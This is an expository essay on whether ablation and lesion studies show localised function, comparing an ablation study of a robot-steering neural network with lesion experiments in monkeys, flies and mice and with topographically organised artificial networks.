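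Zero and mean ablation should agree when mean activations are close to zero, because there is then little constant push to remove. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this by comparing the performance lost under each method in seven language models. In five models with mean activations very close to zero, the correlation between the two losses was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the means were often clearly different from zero, it was 0.541. Any ReLU unit that is ever active has a positive mean, so the choice of method should matter in the robot network.

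A constant push matters less when a component's contribution varies strongly with the input. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing five attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B relies on for school mathematics problems. Performance on these problems dropped by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, while general performance hardly changed under either. Removing five random heads caused a drop of about 6% on the same problems. The loss of a constant push can't explain this result, because mean ablation would have left the push in place.

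Averaging a unit's weights is different from averaging its activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing removed weights with the average of all the weights had almost the same effect as setting them to zero. This was expected, because the average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. A similar check on the robot network would provide little evidence about constant pushes, because a unit's weights can average zero while its mean activation is large.

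There are also reasons to prefer zero. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean harmed their ReLU networks more than fixing them at zero. This may be because many units are inactive on most inputs. If a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the others, its mean is 1. Fixing it at the mean changes its activation on every image, while fixing it at zero changes it on only one in ten.

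Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use the same split into a mean and a deviation, but they used zero ablation for their experiments on mathematical reasoning because the problems differed too much in length and content for a sensible average. In a trial of mean ablation, removing five heads linked to reasoning lowered a competition mathematics score from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five others. They therefore treat a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when nothing replaces them. Such evidence would not be enough for the robot study, in which the purpose of each removed group was inferred from the direction of the shift.

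### Whether a constant push counts as a function

The best reply is that neurons that always push the output the same way still play a causal role, and can be essential. Removing them makes the robot's action worse or at least different, and training determined how strongly they push.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations in language models are thousands of times larger than typical ones and barely change with the input. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means (mean ablation) left it at 68.94%. Setting four ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model's accuracy depended on the constant value of these large activations, but mean ablation alone would have suggested that they do nothing.

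Researchers still disagree about why models develop massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with explicit constants in their attention layers did not develop them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they still appeared in models given a separate protected channel for storing a constant. They may be a side effect of the architecture, but the models clearly depend on them.

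The same could be true of the robot's groups, so it would be wrong to dismiss their constant pushes as an artifact of zero ablation. But a constant push in the last hidden layer is much easier to replace than a massive activation, which affects attention in later layers. The robot's readout already has a constant, c, and in the worked example, adding 0.6 to c after zero ablation gives exactly the same outputs as mean ablation. Changing one number outside the group therefore restores the full effect of the constant push, though it could not restore the group's response to the wire.

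Not every consequence of trained weights is a learned function. Each readout weight starts as a random number, and some may keep their original sign because changing it would not have reduced the training error. A group could then push the output left in the trained network because it happened to do so before training.

### Controls and what each view predicts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions "predictive of social emotions" in a dead salmon. The paper warns that methods for explaining networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it argues for testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For the robot study, this means running the three controls it lacked, for which the three views predict different results.

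| Control, using zero ablation | Training produces specialised parts | Function is spread over interacting units | The readout fixes the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, last hidden layer | The direction varies between images more than after training | No clear prediction, since units in this layer do not interact | Each unit has one direction, and so do most groups |
| Random groups instead of neighbours | Less consistent shifts if related units are neighbours, no difference if they are scattered | No difference | No difference |
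| Groups in the 400-unit layer | Directions stay fixed after training, but less so in untrained networks | Directions often vary, and the effects of two removals do not add up | Directions vary more than in the last hidden layer, with or without training |

We can make the prediction more exact for an untrained network whose readout weights are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. A group's activations on each image form an arrow with one coordinate per unit. If the arrows for two images are θ degrees apart, the chance that removing the group shifts the two outputs in opposite directions is θ/180. ReLU activations are never negative, so the angle is at most 90 degrees and the chance is at most one half. In the worked example, the arrows for the left and right curves are about 27 degrees apart, so the chance is about 15%.

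The layers of an untrained network may also reduce these angles. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) explains that very deep ReLU networks with random weights give nearly the same output for every input. The robot network has only five hidden layers, so most of the similarity would have to come from the photographs.

The formula also shows that the readout alone doesn't guarantee a perfect record. The robot study had 50 groups and two relevant outputs, so there were 100 directions to check. If the activations for the two least similar images were 9 degrees apart in every group, random readout weights would reverse about five of the 100 directions between those two images alone. The reversals would mostly affect groups with a small constant push, where they would be easy to overlook. If Lillian and colleagues really had no exceptions, either the activations were extremely similar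 or training had made the weights within each group more uniform in sign. Running an untrained network on the same 24 images would help separate these explanations, provided the researchers also compared the angles between activations.

Removing random groups tests whether the choice of neighbouring units made any difference. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how to run such a control on a language model, by choosing the five attention heads that matter most for a copying task on one part of the data, removing them on another part, and comparing the damage with that from 1,000 random draws of heads. Removing the chosen heads clearly damaged copying more than removing random ones did (p = 0.001). The evidence that they mattered specifically for copying was much weaker, since the comparison with an arithmetic task gave p = 0.078 and a repeat gave 0.274.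 Random groups can therefore show that the chosen units are important, but showing that they are specialised requires a second task or, for the robot, a comparison between kinds of wire.

The 400-unit layer is a useful test because the readout does not fix the direction there. However, if the images are very similar, nearly the same units in the 200-unit layer will be active each time, and the direction may still stay the same. A fixed direction in the 400-unit layer would be evidence for specialised parts only if it were clearly more common in trained networks than in untrained ones.

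## Whether brain lesions shift behaviour in one fixed direction

If the robot networks localise function as the brain does, silencing a group of cells in a brain should also shift the animal's movement in one direction, whatever the animal sees. Neuroscientists can test this by using drugs, cooling or light to silence a small group of cells temporarily. In some circuits, the movement always shifts in the same direction, but in one of the best-studied circuits, the direction of the error depends on where the target is.

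### Silencing part of an eye-movement map

People and monkeys look around with *saccades*, jumps of the eyes that last only tens of milliseconds. The superior colliculus, the midbrain structure in Sprague's experiments on cats, helps to produce them. Each side of the brain has one colliculus, which contains a map of the opposite half of the visual field. Krauzlis, Goffart and Hafed (2017), in *Neuronal control of fixation and fixational eye movements*, explain that cells at the front of the map respond to targets near the centre of gaze, and cells further back respond to targets further out. It is therefore a map of places to look, unlike the motor cortex's map of the body. Each cell fires most strongly before its preferred saccade and less strongly before similar ones, so a whole patch of cells is active before each saccade.

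In 1988 Lee, Rohrer and Sparks silenced part of this patch in monkeys with small injections of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Goossens and Van Opstal (2006), in *Dynamic Ensemble Coding of Saccades in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, report that saccades to the location represented by the silenced site still landed accurately. Saccades to nearby locations missed in the direction away from that location. Those meant to be smaller than the site's preferred saccade fell short, and those meant to be larger went too far.

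The injections also slowed the saccades. Measuring only speed would therefore have shown a shift in one direction, as in the robot study, even though the landing points had errors in opposite directions.

### Averaging and summing

The pattern of errors is evidence about how the brain combines many cells into one movement. Let aᵢ be how strongly cell i fires and pᵢ its preferred saccade. Under *vector averaging*, the saccade is the average of the preferred saccades, weighted by firing:

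S = Σ aᵢpᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Under *vector summation*, each cell adds a contribution in proportion to its firing, and nothing divides the total by the overall activity:

S = k Σ aᵢpᵢ

where k is a constant.

Suppose there is a cell for every 10 degrees along a line, and the three cells nearest the target fire equally. A target at 0 degrees activates the cells that prefer −10, 0 and +10, and a target at +20 activates those that prefer +10, +20 and +30. If each active cell fires with strength 1 and k is one third, both rules give the correct saccade. The table shows what happens after an experimenter silences the +10 cell.

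| Target | Cells still firing | Averaging | Error | Summing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10, 0 | −5 | −5 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| 10 | 0, 20 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | −3.3 |
| 20 | 20, 30 | 25 | +5 | 16.7 | −3.3 |

Under averaging, the errors point away from 10 degrees on both sides, and a saccade to 10 degrees is still accurate because the two remaining cells balance each other. Under summing, every saccade loses the same 3.3 degrees. Lee, Rohrer and Sparks's results match averaging and are evidence against this simple form of summing.

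The robot's readout never divides by the total activity, so it works like the summing rule. The robot showed the pattern that the experimenters did not find in the colliculus.

### A summing rule that stops

Goossens and Van Opstal nevertheless argue that the brain sums the cells' contributions. In their model, every *spike*, or electrical pulse, from a cell in the colliculus adds a small fixed movement, whose size and direction depend on the cell's place in the map. They recorded from 139 cells in four monkeys. For 25 of these cells, they also made the monkeys blink by puffing air at them around the start of some saccades, which slowed the eye movement and bent its path. During these saccades, the cells fired more slowly but for longer, so the number of spikes hardly changed. The running count of spikes still matched how far the eye had travelled along the straight path to the target.

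To explain the 1988 errors, Goossens and Van Opstal added one assumption: the saccade stops when the total number of spikes reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose each of the three cells in the example normally fires 10 spikes, and each spike adds one thirtieth of the cell's preferred saccade. The saccade then stops after 30 spikes. With the +10 cell silent, the other two cells have to fire 15 spikes each to reach the threshold. For the target at 20, this gives

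(15 × 20 + 15 × 30) / 30 = 25

The same calculation gives −5 for the target at 0 and 10 for the target at 10, exactly as averaging does. Spikes also arrive at only two-thirds of the normal rate, which would explain why the saccades were slower.

The researchers tested the idea by removing a patch one millimetre wide from their recorded activity and feeding the rest into a model of the brainstem. The simulated saccades had errors very similar to those of the real monkeys. Removing larger patches made the saccades too short, because the remaining cells never reached the threshold. Injections of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, also shorten saccades in monkeys.

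We therefore can't tell from the 1988 experiment whether the brain averages or sums with a threshold. Goossens and Van Opstal found that the colliculus sends out roughly the same number of spikes for saccades of different sizes, as a fixed threshold would require, but they did not interfere with the threshold. They also mention earlier models that reconcile summation with the errors through interactions between cells in the colliculus. The robot's readout has no equivalent of any of these mechanisms.

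### When gaze settles to one side

Silencing part of the same map has a steadier effect when a monkey keeps its gaze on a target. Hafed, Goffart and Krauzlis (2008), in *Superior Colliculus Inactivation Causes Stable Offsets in Eye Position during Tracking*, had monkeys track the invisible midpoint between two moving stimuli, so the goal was near the centre of gaze and the visible stimuli were further out. After the researchers silenced cells representing the goal, the monkeys' gaze settled to one side of it, away from the location those cells represent. The size of this offset depended on the silenced site and on how uncertain the goal's position was. Problems with making or suppressing saccades could not fully explain the offset.

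The same researchers found a similar offset when monkeys looked at a stationary target (Goffart, Hafed and Krauzlis, 2012, *Visual Fixation as Equilibrium*). They treated the experiment as a test between two theories, one of which held that the front of the colliculus contains a specialised zone that keeps the eyes still by preventing saccades. This theory was plausible because cells there fire steadily while a monkey looks at a target and mostly pause during saccades. If it were right, silencing those cells should have made the eyes unsteady. Instead, the monkeys made fewer of the tiny saccades that normally occur when they look at something, and their gaze rested slightly to one side.

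This supported the second theory, in which gaze comes to rest where activity in the two colliculi balances. Suppose a target lies d degrees to the right of the centre of gaze, and activity is 100 + 20d in the left colliculus and 100 − 20d in the right. The two balance when d is 0. If an injection removes a fifth of the activity in the right colliculus, they balance when

0.8 × (100 − 20d) = 100 + 20d

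which gives d ≈ −0.56. The eyes therefore come to rest about half a degree to the right of the target. At that point the target's image falls further into the part of the visual field that the weakened colliculus represents, which raises its activity enough to restore the balance. These numbers are invented, but the direction is right: in one experiment that Krauzlis and colleagues show, an injection into the right colliculus shifted gaze to the right and down.

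Lillian and colleagues took a consistent shift as evidence that a group of neurons had its own function, whereas Goffart and colleagues took one as evidence against a specialised fixation zone and for a distributed representation of target position. Goffart and colleagues' conclusion had better support because the fixation-zone and distributed theories predicted different results, and because they measured more than the direction of the shift.

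The offsets are also compatible with Lee, Rohrer and Sparks's finding of errors in opposite directions. During fixation, the target stays near the centre of gaze, and therefore on one side of the location that the silenced cells represent. Averaging then shifts the estimate of its position the same way each time. A shift can thus look fixed because an experiment tests targets on only one side of that location. Even during fixation, the direction of the offset depended on both the injected site and the target's size.

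Other parts of the brain act more like pairs that push behaviour in opposite directions. Goffart (2025), in *Neurophysiology of Gaze Direction as Poly-Equilibrium*, reviews experiments on the caudal fastigial nuclei, two structures deep in the cerebellum. Silencing one of them in a monkey shifts gaze towards the silenced side, and making its cells more active shifts gaze the other way. The offset is about the same size whether or not the monkey's head is free to move, so silencing affects where the monkey directs its gaze rather than how its eyes sit in their sockets. *A Causal Role for the Cortical Frontal Eye Fields in Microsaccade Deployment* reports that cooling one of the frontal eye fields, areas of cortex that help control gaze, also produced a consistent shift, moving fixation towards the intact side in each of three monkeys.

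Visual feedback can hide such a push. According to Goffart, damage to one side of a parietal area makes monkeys' eyes drift in the dark, but not in the light, because visual signals cancel the drift. Something similar could happen to a moving robot. Suppose it steps sideways by half the distance between the wire and the centre of the camera's view, and an ablation adds a constant push of 0.2 centimetres to the right. The robot would drift right until the wire was 0.4 centimetres left of centre, where its response to the wire would cancel the push. After that, its sideways steps along a straight wire would be normal, but it would stay 0.4 centimetres too far right. Lillian and colleagues tested still images, which can reveal the push but not whether the robot would correct for it.

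### Steering cells in flies and mice

A fly's brain controls its legs through *descending neurons*, which carry signals to the nerve cord. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, studied a type called DNa02, which has one cell on each side of the brain. They recorded from both cells at once in four flies walking on a ball. How fast a fly turned depended almost perfectly linearly on the difference between the two firing rates:

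turning speed = k(R − L)

Here R and L are the firing rates of the right and left cells, k is a constant, and positive values mean turning right. If this equation also describes cause and effect, silencing the right cell changes the turn by −kR. A firing rate can't be negative, so the turn would always shift to the left, in proportion to how strongly the cell would have fired. The arithmetic is the same for removing a ReLU unit that feeds directly into the robot's steering.

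The results of activating one cell fit the equation. Rayshubskiy's team used light to activate DNa02 on one side, and the flies turned slightly towards that side on average. In *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila*, brief pulses of light to one DNa02 cell also turned the flies towards that cell's side, mainly by shortening the strides of the three legs there. Activating both cells slowed the flies without turning them.

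The evidence from silencing is much weaker. Rayshubskiy and colleagues silenced the DNa02 cells only on both sides at once, so they could not see whether losing one cell shifts a fly in a fixed direction. The flies turned their bodies as fast as before, whereas the equation predicts that, with both rates at zero, they would stop turning if these two cells did all the steering. Silencing another type of steering neuron, DNa01, did not change this speed either, although it reduced sideways movement and made the flies less likely to pivot on the inner back leg. Silencing either type made the flies take longer, less frequent steps. The researchers call all these effects weak and warn that the genetic tools also affected a few other types of cell. They think silencing DNa02 had so little effect because it is only one of many steering neurons, which fits the earlier examples of parts that back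 each other up.

The case that DNa02 is a steering cell therefore rests mostly on recordings. Flies turned towards an antenna when the researchers used light to activate its smell receptors, and away from it when they activated its heat receptors. In both cases, the DNa02 cell on the side of the turn fired more, so its activity followed the fly's action and not the side of the stimulus. When the researchers disturbed a fly's internal sense of direction, the cell also often fired just before the fly corrected its course.

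Experiments on mice have tested one-sided silencing, which the fly study did not. *Basal ganglia–spinal cord pathway that commands locomotor gait asymmetries in mice* describes brainstem neurons, called Chx10 Gi neurons, that send commands to the spinal cord. Activating them on one side makes a mouse turn to that side, and inhibiting them on one side makes it turn to the opposite side. This is the closest match to the robot result, since the direction depends on which side the experimenter silences.

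A consistent bias can still depend on what the animal is doing. Injecting the toxin 6-OHDA into one side of a mouse's brain, a standard way to imitate Parkinson's disease, makes the mouse tend to turn one way. In *Restoration of locomotor function following stimulation of the A13 region*, stimulating that region with light increased this turning in injured mice, but the increase was no longer significant when the researchers counted only periods of walking.

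Another experiment on flies partly supports the robot study's assumption that a group's role is the opposite of the shift its removal causes. *Bi-directional Control of Walking Behavior by Horizontal Optic Flow Sensors* (2018) examines HS cells, which detect horizontal motion across a fly's view and lie upstream of the descending neurons. Exciting and inhibiting these cells made flies turn in opposite directions, as the assumption requires. But when the researchers excited or inhibited the cells equally on both sides of the brain, the flies slowed down in both cases. Someone who had only inhibited the cells might have wrongly concluded that their role was to speed up walking. The assumption can therefore hold for one output of a circuit and fail for another.

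### Spatial neglect and the middle of a line

Human brain damage can also cause a steady bias. Goffart notes that after an acute stroke in one hemisphere, patients' eyes and heads turn towards the damaged side, even while they explore a scene. *Spatial neglect*, which usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, looks similar at first. People with this condition fail to notice or respond to things on their left. When asked to mark the middle of a horizontal line, they typically mark a point too far to the right.

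This error is not a constant push to the right, because it changes with the length of the line. It usually grows as the line gets longer, and on very short lines many patients make the opposite mistake and mark a point to the left of the middle. A constant push would move the mark to the right on every line. So would a push in proportion to the line's length, although it would move the mark less on short lines. The reversal requires something more, such as

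error = 0.1 × (length − 3 cm)

With these invented numbers, a patient would mark a 20-centimetre line 1.7 centimetres too far right, a 3-centimetre line correctly, and a 1-centimetre line 0.2 centimetres too far left. A study that used only long lines would miss the reversal and report a fixed direction.

Researchers disagree about what causes the reversal. One proposal is that patients mentally extend short lines to the left. The direction of the patients' errors depends on the stimulus, as it did for Lee, Rohrer and Sparks's monkeys, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because strokes often damage many areas at once, and marking a line requires judging its length as well as moving. The errors may not involve a shift in gaze. Patients with neglect often have damage to the parietal cortex, but according to Goffart, parietal damage in monkeys does not shift where they look when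 they fixate a target.

### Circuits that resemble the robot

The robot groups behave most like the brainstem neurons that turn a mouse and, if the equation for DNa02 is right, the descending neurons that steer a fly. These mouse and fly neurons are close to the output, and the direction in which they turn the animal depends on which side of the body they influence. The caudal fastigial nuclei are a looser match because they act on gaze through other structures. These comparisons don't require each robot group to represent a particular kind of wire.

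The superior colliculus is a better example of localisation than any of these circuits. Its neighbouring cells represent neighbouring places, so an injection at one site affects a known part of the visual field. Yet silencing one site makes saccades miss in opposite directions, depending on the target. If the robot's groups had been localised like these cells, and the network had averaged them, removing a group should sometimes have shifted the action left and sometimes right. A fixed direction is therefore poor evidence for this kind of localisation.

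## Whether a layer without a spatial layout can have regions

The superior colliculus can have regions because each of its cells has a location in the tissue, and an injection silences the cells around the needle. Lillian and colleagues described the groups they removed from the robot network as "spatially adjacent neurons", but the 200 units in that layer have no spatial positions. They are only numbered in a list, and a programmer can reorder the list without changing what the network does.

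### Swapping two units

Take a layer with two ReLU units, two inputs and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = 0.5h₁ − h₂

Inputs of 3 and 1 give activations of 5 and 0, so the output is 2.5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give activations of 0 and 3, so the output is −3.

We can now swap the two units, moving each unit's incoming weights and readout weight with it. The first unit now computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), with a readout weight of −1, and the second computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), with a readout weight of 0.5. For inputs of 3 and 1, the activations are 0 and 5, and the output is still 2.5. For inputs of 1 and 4, the output is still −3. The swap doesn't change the output for any inputs, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

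*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. If π is any reordering of the hidden units, then

Σ a_π(j) σ(w_π(j)·x + b_π(j)) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and constant of unit j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight, and σ is the function that turns its sum into an activation. Hecht-Nielsen pointed this out in 1990, according to *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026). A layer of d units has d! equivalent orderings, whatever the activation function (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses this to count redundant networks). For 200 units, that is about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ orderings.

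There are about 3 × 10¹⁸⁴ ways to divide 200 units into ten groups of 20. For any of these divisions, the layer can be reordered so that each group is a block of neighbouring units, and the reordered network steers the robot in exactly the same way. Whether two units are neighbours therefore depends only on how the units are numbered.

Ordinary training doesn't make neighbouring units more alike than distant ones, though training that treated nearby units differently could. The starting weights are independent random draws, dropout selects units regardless of their number, and the same rule updates every unit. Units 1 and 2 are therefore no more likely to end up similar than units 1 and 150, so the ten blocks in the robot study were in effect ten random groups.

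### What convolution preserves

Lillian and colleagues expected neighbouring neurons to be alike because convolution preserves spatial information. This is correct for the convolutional layers, where neighbouring units within one sheet detect the same feature in overlapping patches of the photograph. Shuffling them would ruin the next layer, because each small patch it takes as input would then combine unrelated parts of the photograph. Removing the units at one place in every sheet should make the network partly blind there, much as damage to primary visual cortex does in an animal. But the order of the sheets is arbitrary, so a programmer could renumber the ten sheets in the robot's last convolutional layer as freely as the two units above.

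The spatial layout ends at the 400-unit layer, which is fully connected. Information about the wire's position can still pass through, so a unit in the 200-unit layer might respond only to wires on the left. But nothing in the design or the training would put a similar unit next to it. The argument fails because a layer can carry information about space without having its units arranged spatially.

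### Wiring that has a length

If two distant neurons in a brain swapped places and kept all their connections, the fibres linking them to their partners would have to be longer, which would take up more room and use more energy. Béna and Goodman cite evidence that the total length of the brain's wiring is near its minimum and that most of its parts are close to their best positions. The exceptions include long-range connections, so the brain's layout must balance short wiring against the demands of processing information.

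This economy favours regions in the brain. Cells with similar functions tend to need connections to the same partners, and placing the cells together keeps those connections short. Connections in an ordinary artificial network have no length, so its training does not favour regions in this way. Researchers can change that by giving each unit coordinates and making training depend on the distances between units.

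### An agent that pays for long connections

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) is the closest later test of the robot claim. Its networks, like those in the robot study, learned to choose movements by trial and error. They controlled agents on small grids. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In another, it had to reach a goal on a two- or three-dimensional grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The network received each object's coordinates relative to the agent, passed them through two hidden layers of 32 units, and chose one step at a time.

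Soligo and colleagues placed the layers one unit of distance apart and spread the units of each layer along a line of length 1. They then added a penalty to the training:

L = λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Here d is the length of a connection, w is its weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A connection straight to the next layer has length 1, and the longest possible connection has length about 1.41. With a weight of 2, the penalty before multiplying by λ is about 0.10 for the straight connection and about 0.66 for the longest. Because of the logarithm, one large weight also gets a smaller penalty than two smaller weights with the same total, so training tends to keep a few strong, short connections.

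The training program also swapped units at regular intervals. It took the ten most strongly connected units in each layer, tried swapping each with others in the layer, and kept the swap that reduced the penalty most. Like the two-unit swap, these swaps leave the output unchanged, but here they change the penalty, because it depends on each unit's position.

To find modules without relying on the eye, the researchers started from the *Louvain algorithm*, which divides a network into communities with unusually strong internal connections. It looks for a division with a high value of

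Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

where the sum covers pairs of units in the same community, Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of unit i's connections, and m is the total for the network. The second term is the strength expected if the same totals were wired at random.

The standard algorithm often split modules at layer boundaries, so Soligo's team merged adjacent communities whenever this improved a combined score. The score measured *isolation* (the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it) and agreement with a second division, based on which units' activities rose and fell together.

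On the flat grids, the method found one module for moving left and right (the X axis) and another for moving up and down (the Y axis). On the three-dimensional grid, it also found a third, for moving forward and backward. The researchers then either disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50 or reversed the parameters' signs, and ran 10,000 games. These are the results for one strongly penalised network in the key task.

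| Change | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.03% | 48.97% | 94% |
| Y module disabled | 2.38% | 97.62% | 35% |
| X module disabled | 97.05% | 2.95% | 39% |
| Y module reversed | 98.64% | 1.36% | 14% |
| X module reversed | 1.07% | 98.93% | 8% |

The agent had to move on every turn, so fewer vertical moves necessarily meant more horizontal ones. This weakens the apparent double dissociation from disabling the modules, and the gender test in GPT-2 had the same problem. The modules also extend to the output actions, so a value of −50 may have lowered the scores of those actions directly, regardless of what the hidden units did.

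The three-dimensional task is more informative because a loss on one axis doesn't determine what happens on each of the other two. Disabling the left/right module reduced left and right moves from 42.55% to 6.18% of the total, while up and down moves hardly changed (21.33% to 22.59%).

Reversing a module is the best evidence of what it does. In the intact key network, when a vertical move ended a game, the agent won 37 times for every loss. With the Y module reversed, it lost 103 times for every win. If the module had only made vertical moves more likely, reversing it should have made them rarer, but the agent moved vertically almost all the time. It lost about once per hundred moves, which fits an agent that pushed against the wrong wall until the 100-move limit ended the game. The module therefore seems to have computed which way the agent should go. In the robot study, by contrast, a group's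 effect had the same direction for every image.

Soligo and colleagues also note that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not increase the share of moves that ended in failure. But the games became much longer, so this measure makes the remaining modules look more competent than they were. In the three-dimensional task, disabling the forward/backward module reduced the share of games won from 77% to 40%.

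The penalty reduced performance even in undamaged networks. At the strength where modules first appeared, average returns fell by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had about 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters.

These results show that a movement network can develop localised modules when distance matters, but they give little support to the claim that the robot network did so without any such pressure. The tasks also made separation easy, because the inputs arrived as separate X and Y coordinates, whereas the robot had to extract everything from a photograph. In the key task, both modules still shared the input that identified the correct key, however strong the penalty. A network trained to play Pong, in which the paddle moves along one axis, formed only one module.

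Space only partly explained the modules. Taking distance out of the penalty, or leaving out the swaps, generally made the modules less isolated, but the difference shrank as the penalty grew stronger. Soligo and colleagues think that a strong penalty leaves so few connections that the network has to form isolated pathways wherever its units lie.

The interventions were necessary because separate modules don't always specialise. In Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, specialisation was weak even with only about a ninth of the possible connections between the modules, and it rose sharply only when almost none remained.

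### Maps in a vision network

Another way to create a layout is to reward neighbouring units for responding alike. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, did this with the *topographic deep artificial neural network*, or TDANN. They placed the units of each convolutional layer on a simulated sheet of cortex and trained the network to learn useful features from unlabelled photographs while reducing a *spatial loss*:

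SL = 1 − corr(r, D)

For pairs of units in the same neighbourhood, r measures how similarly the two units respond to images, and D = 1/(d + 1) measures how close together they are. The loss is 0 if closeness predicts similarity perfectly and 1 if it does not predict it at all.

This training was bound to make neighbours alike, so the test is whether the resulting maps resemble those in the brain. In an early layer, the preferred angle of an edge changed gradually across the sheet. The map included *pinwheels*, points around which the preferred angles are arranged like spokes, as in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. The maps scored 0.64 to 0.83 for smoothness, compared with 0.68 for macaques and 0.28 to 0.39 for networks trained without the spatial loss. They had 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per standard area, fewer than the roughly 3.1 in macaques.

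A later layer developed patches that responded to categories such as faces, bodies and places. Their number and size did not differ significantly from those in the human ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. However, the model also had patches for objects, which the human data lacked. Its face patches lay on either side of one large place patch, an arrangement not found in people. The layout reduced accuracy at recognising objects from 48.5% to 43.9%.

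The match with the brain is partly a result of fitting, because Margalit and colleagues used brain data to choose the weight of the spatial loss. But the same weight worked for several measures in two brain areas, which makes the match more impressive. The layout also shortened the simulated fibres needed to connect active units in successive layers, although training never penalised their length. The principle doesn't explain every map. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports that TDANNs reproduce the division between animate and inanimate objects in ventral visual cortex, but not the arrangement by possible actions in lateral visual cortex.

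### Nouns and verbs on a grid

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied nearly the same loss to a language model similar to GPT-2 Small. They arranged the 784 units at each stage in a 28 by 28 grid and assigned positions at random, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by copying one pattern from layer to layer. Random assignment worked because a unit's original number had no meaning, so training could build a map on any arrangement.

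The researchers compared the model's responses to nouns and verbs, and used *Moran's I* to measure how clustered these preferences were. Moran's I is near 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for perfect clustering. They also blurred the model's activity to imitate *functional MRI* (fMRI), a brain scan that averages the activity of many neighbouring cells.

| System | Clustering of single units | Clustering after blurring |
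|---|---|---|
| Same model without the spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Human cortex, measured with fMRI | not measured | 0.96 |

TopoLM is closer to the human result in both columns. But blurring raised the score of a model with no meaningful layout from 0.11 to 0.60 (top row), so a map can look clustered largely because the measurement averages neighbours.

As in the human data, TopoLM's noun and verb clusters were strong for concrete words (0.80) and weak for abstract ones (0.23). Unlike human language areas, the model did not respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The layout lowered its score on a grammar test from 0.76 to 0.71 but raised its score on a set of other language tasks from 0.65 to 0.68.

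A smooth map does not establish specialisation, because neighbouring units can respond alike without strongly preferring one kind of input. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model that acquires a layout through local connections instead of a spatial loss. When Rathi and colleagues tested it on the same nouns and verbs as TopoLM, its clustering score was higher, at 0.66, but only about a tenth of its units responded significantly differently to the two kinds of word.

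### Lesions and currents on a model's sheet

The maps in TDANN and TopoLM come from recording activity, not from removing units. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) reports the corresponding lesion test on a model that places vision, hearing and language on one continuous sheet. Suppressing the 10% of visual units most selective for faces almost eliminated the model's ability to identify faces but largely preserved its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for any of those other categories left face identification almost intact.

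This is a clear selective deficit, and the face units do lie in clusters. But the researchers chose the units by their responses, not their position, so removing them tests only specialisation. They acknowledge that the same method works in models without a layout. Their model matched human response profiles about as well when they trained it without the spatial loss. To test localisation, they could remove every unit within a small circle on the sheet, whatever its responses, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of units scattered at random. The circular lesion should be more selective only if the layout has real regions.

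Electrical stimulation acts on everything within a small area. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) matched TDANNs to electrodes in the visual cortex of two monkeys and simulated a current whose effect fades with distance. The monkeys had to decide which of two images they had seen. Across stimulation sites, the model's predictions correlated with the shifts in the monkeys' choices (r = 0.53), although the model tended to overestimate their size. A network without a spatial layout could not make these predictions, because it has no distances to determine which units the current reaches.

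### Regions without any space

Some researchers describe networks in terms of brain regions even when no one has defined a space for the network. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop image generators from drawing particular things, such as parachutes. They treat each *linear module*, a whole matrix of weights with its constants, as the counterpart of a *voxel*, the small block of tissue that forms one point in a brain scan. They run the model with a prompt that names the concept and again with empty text, as researchers scan a brain during a task and at rest. The modules whose activity over time is not significantly correlated between the two runs correspond to "task-related brain regions", and the researchers adjust the weights of those modules to erase the concept.

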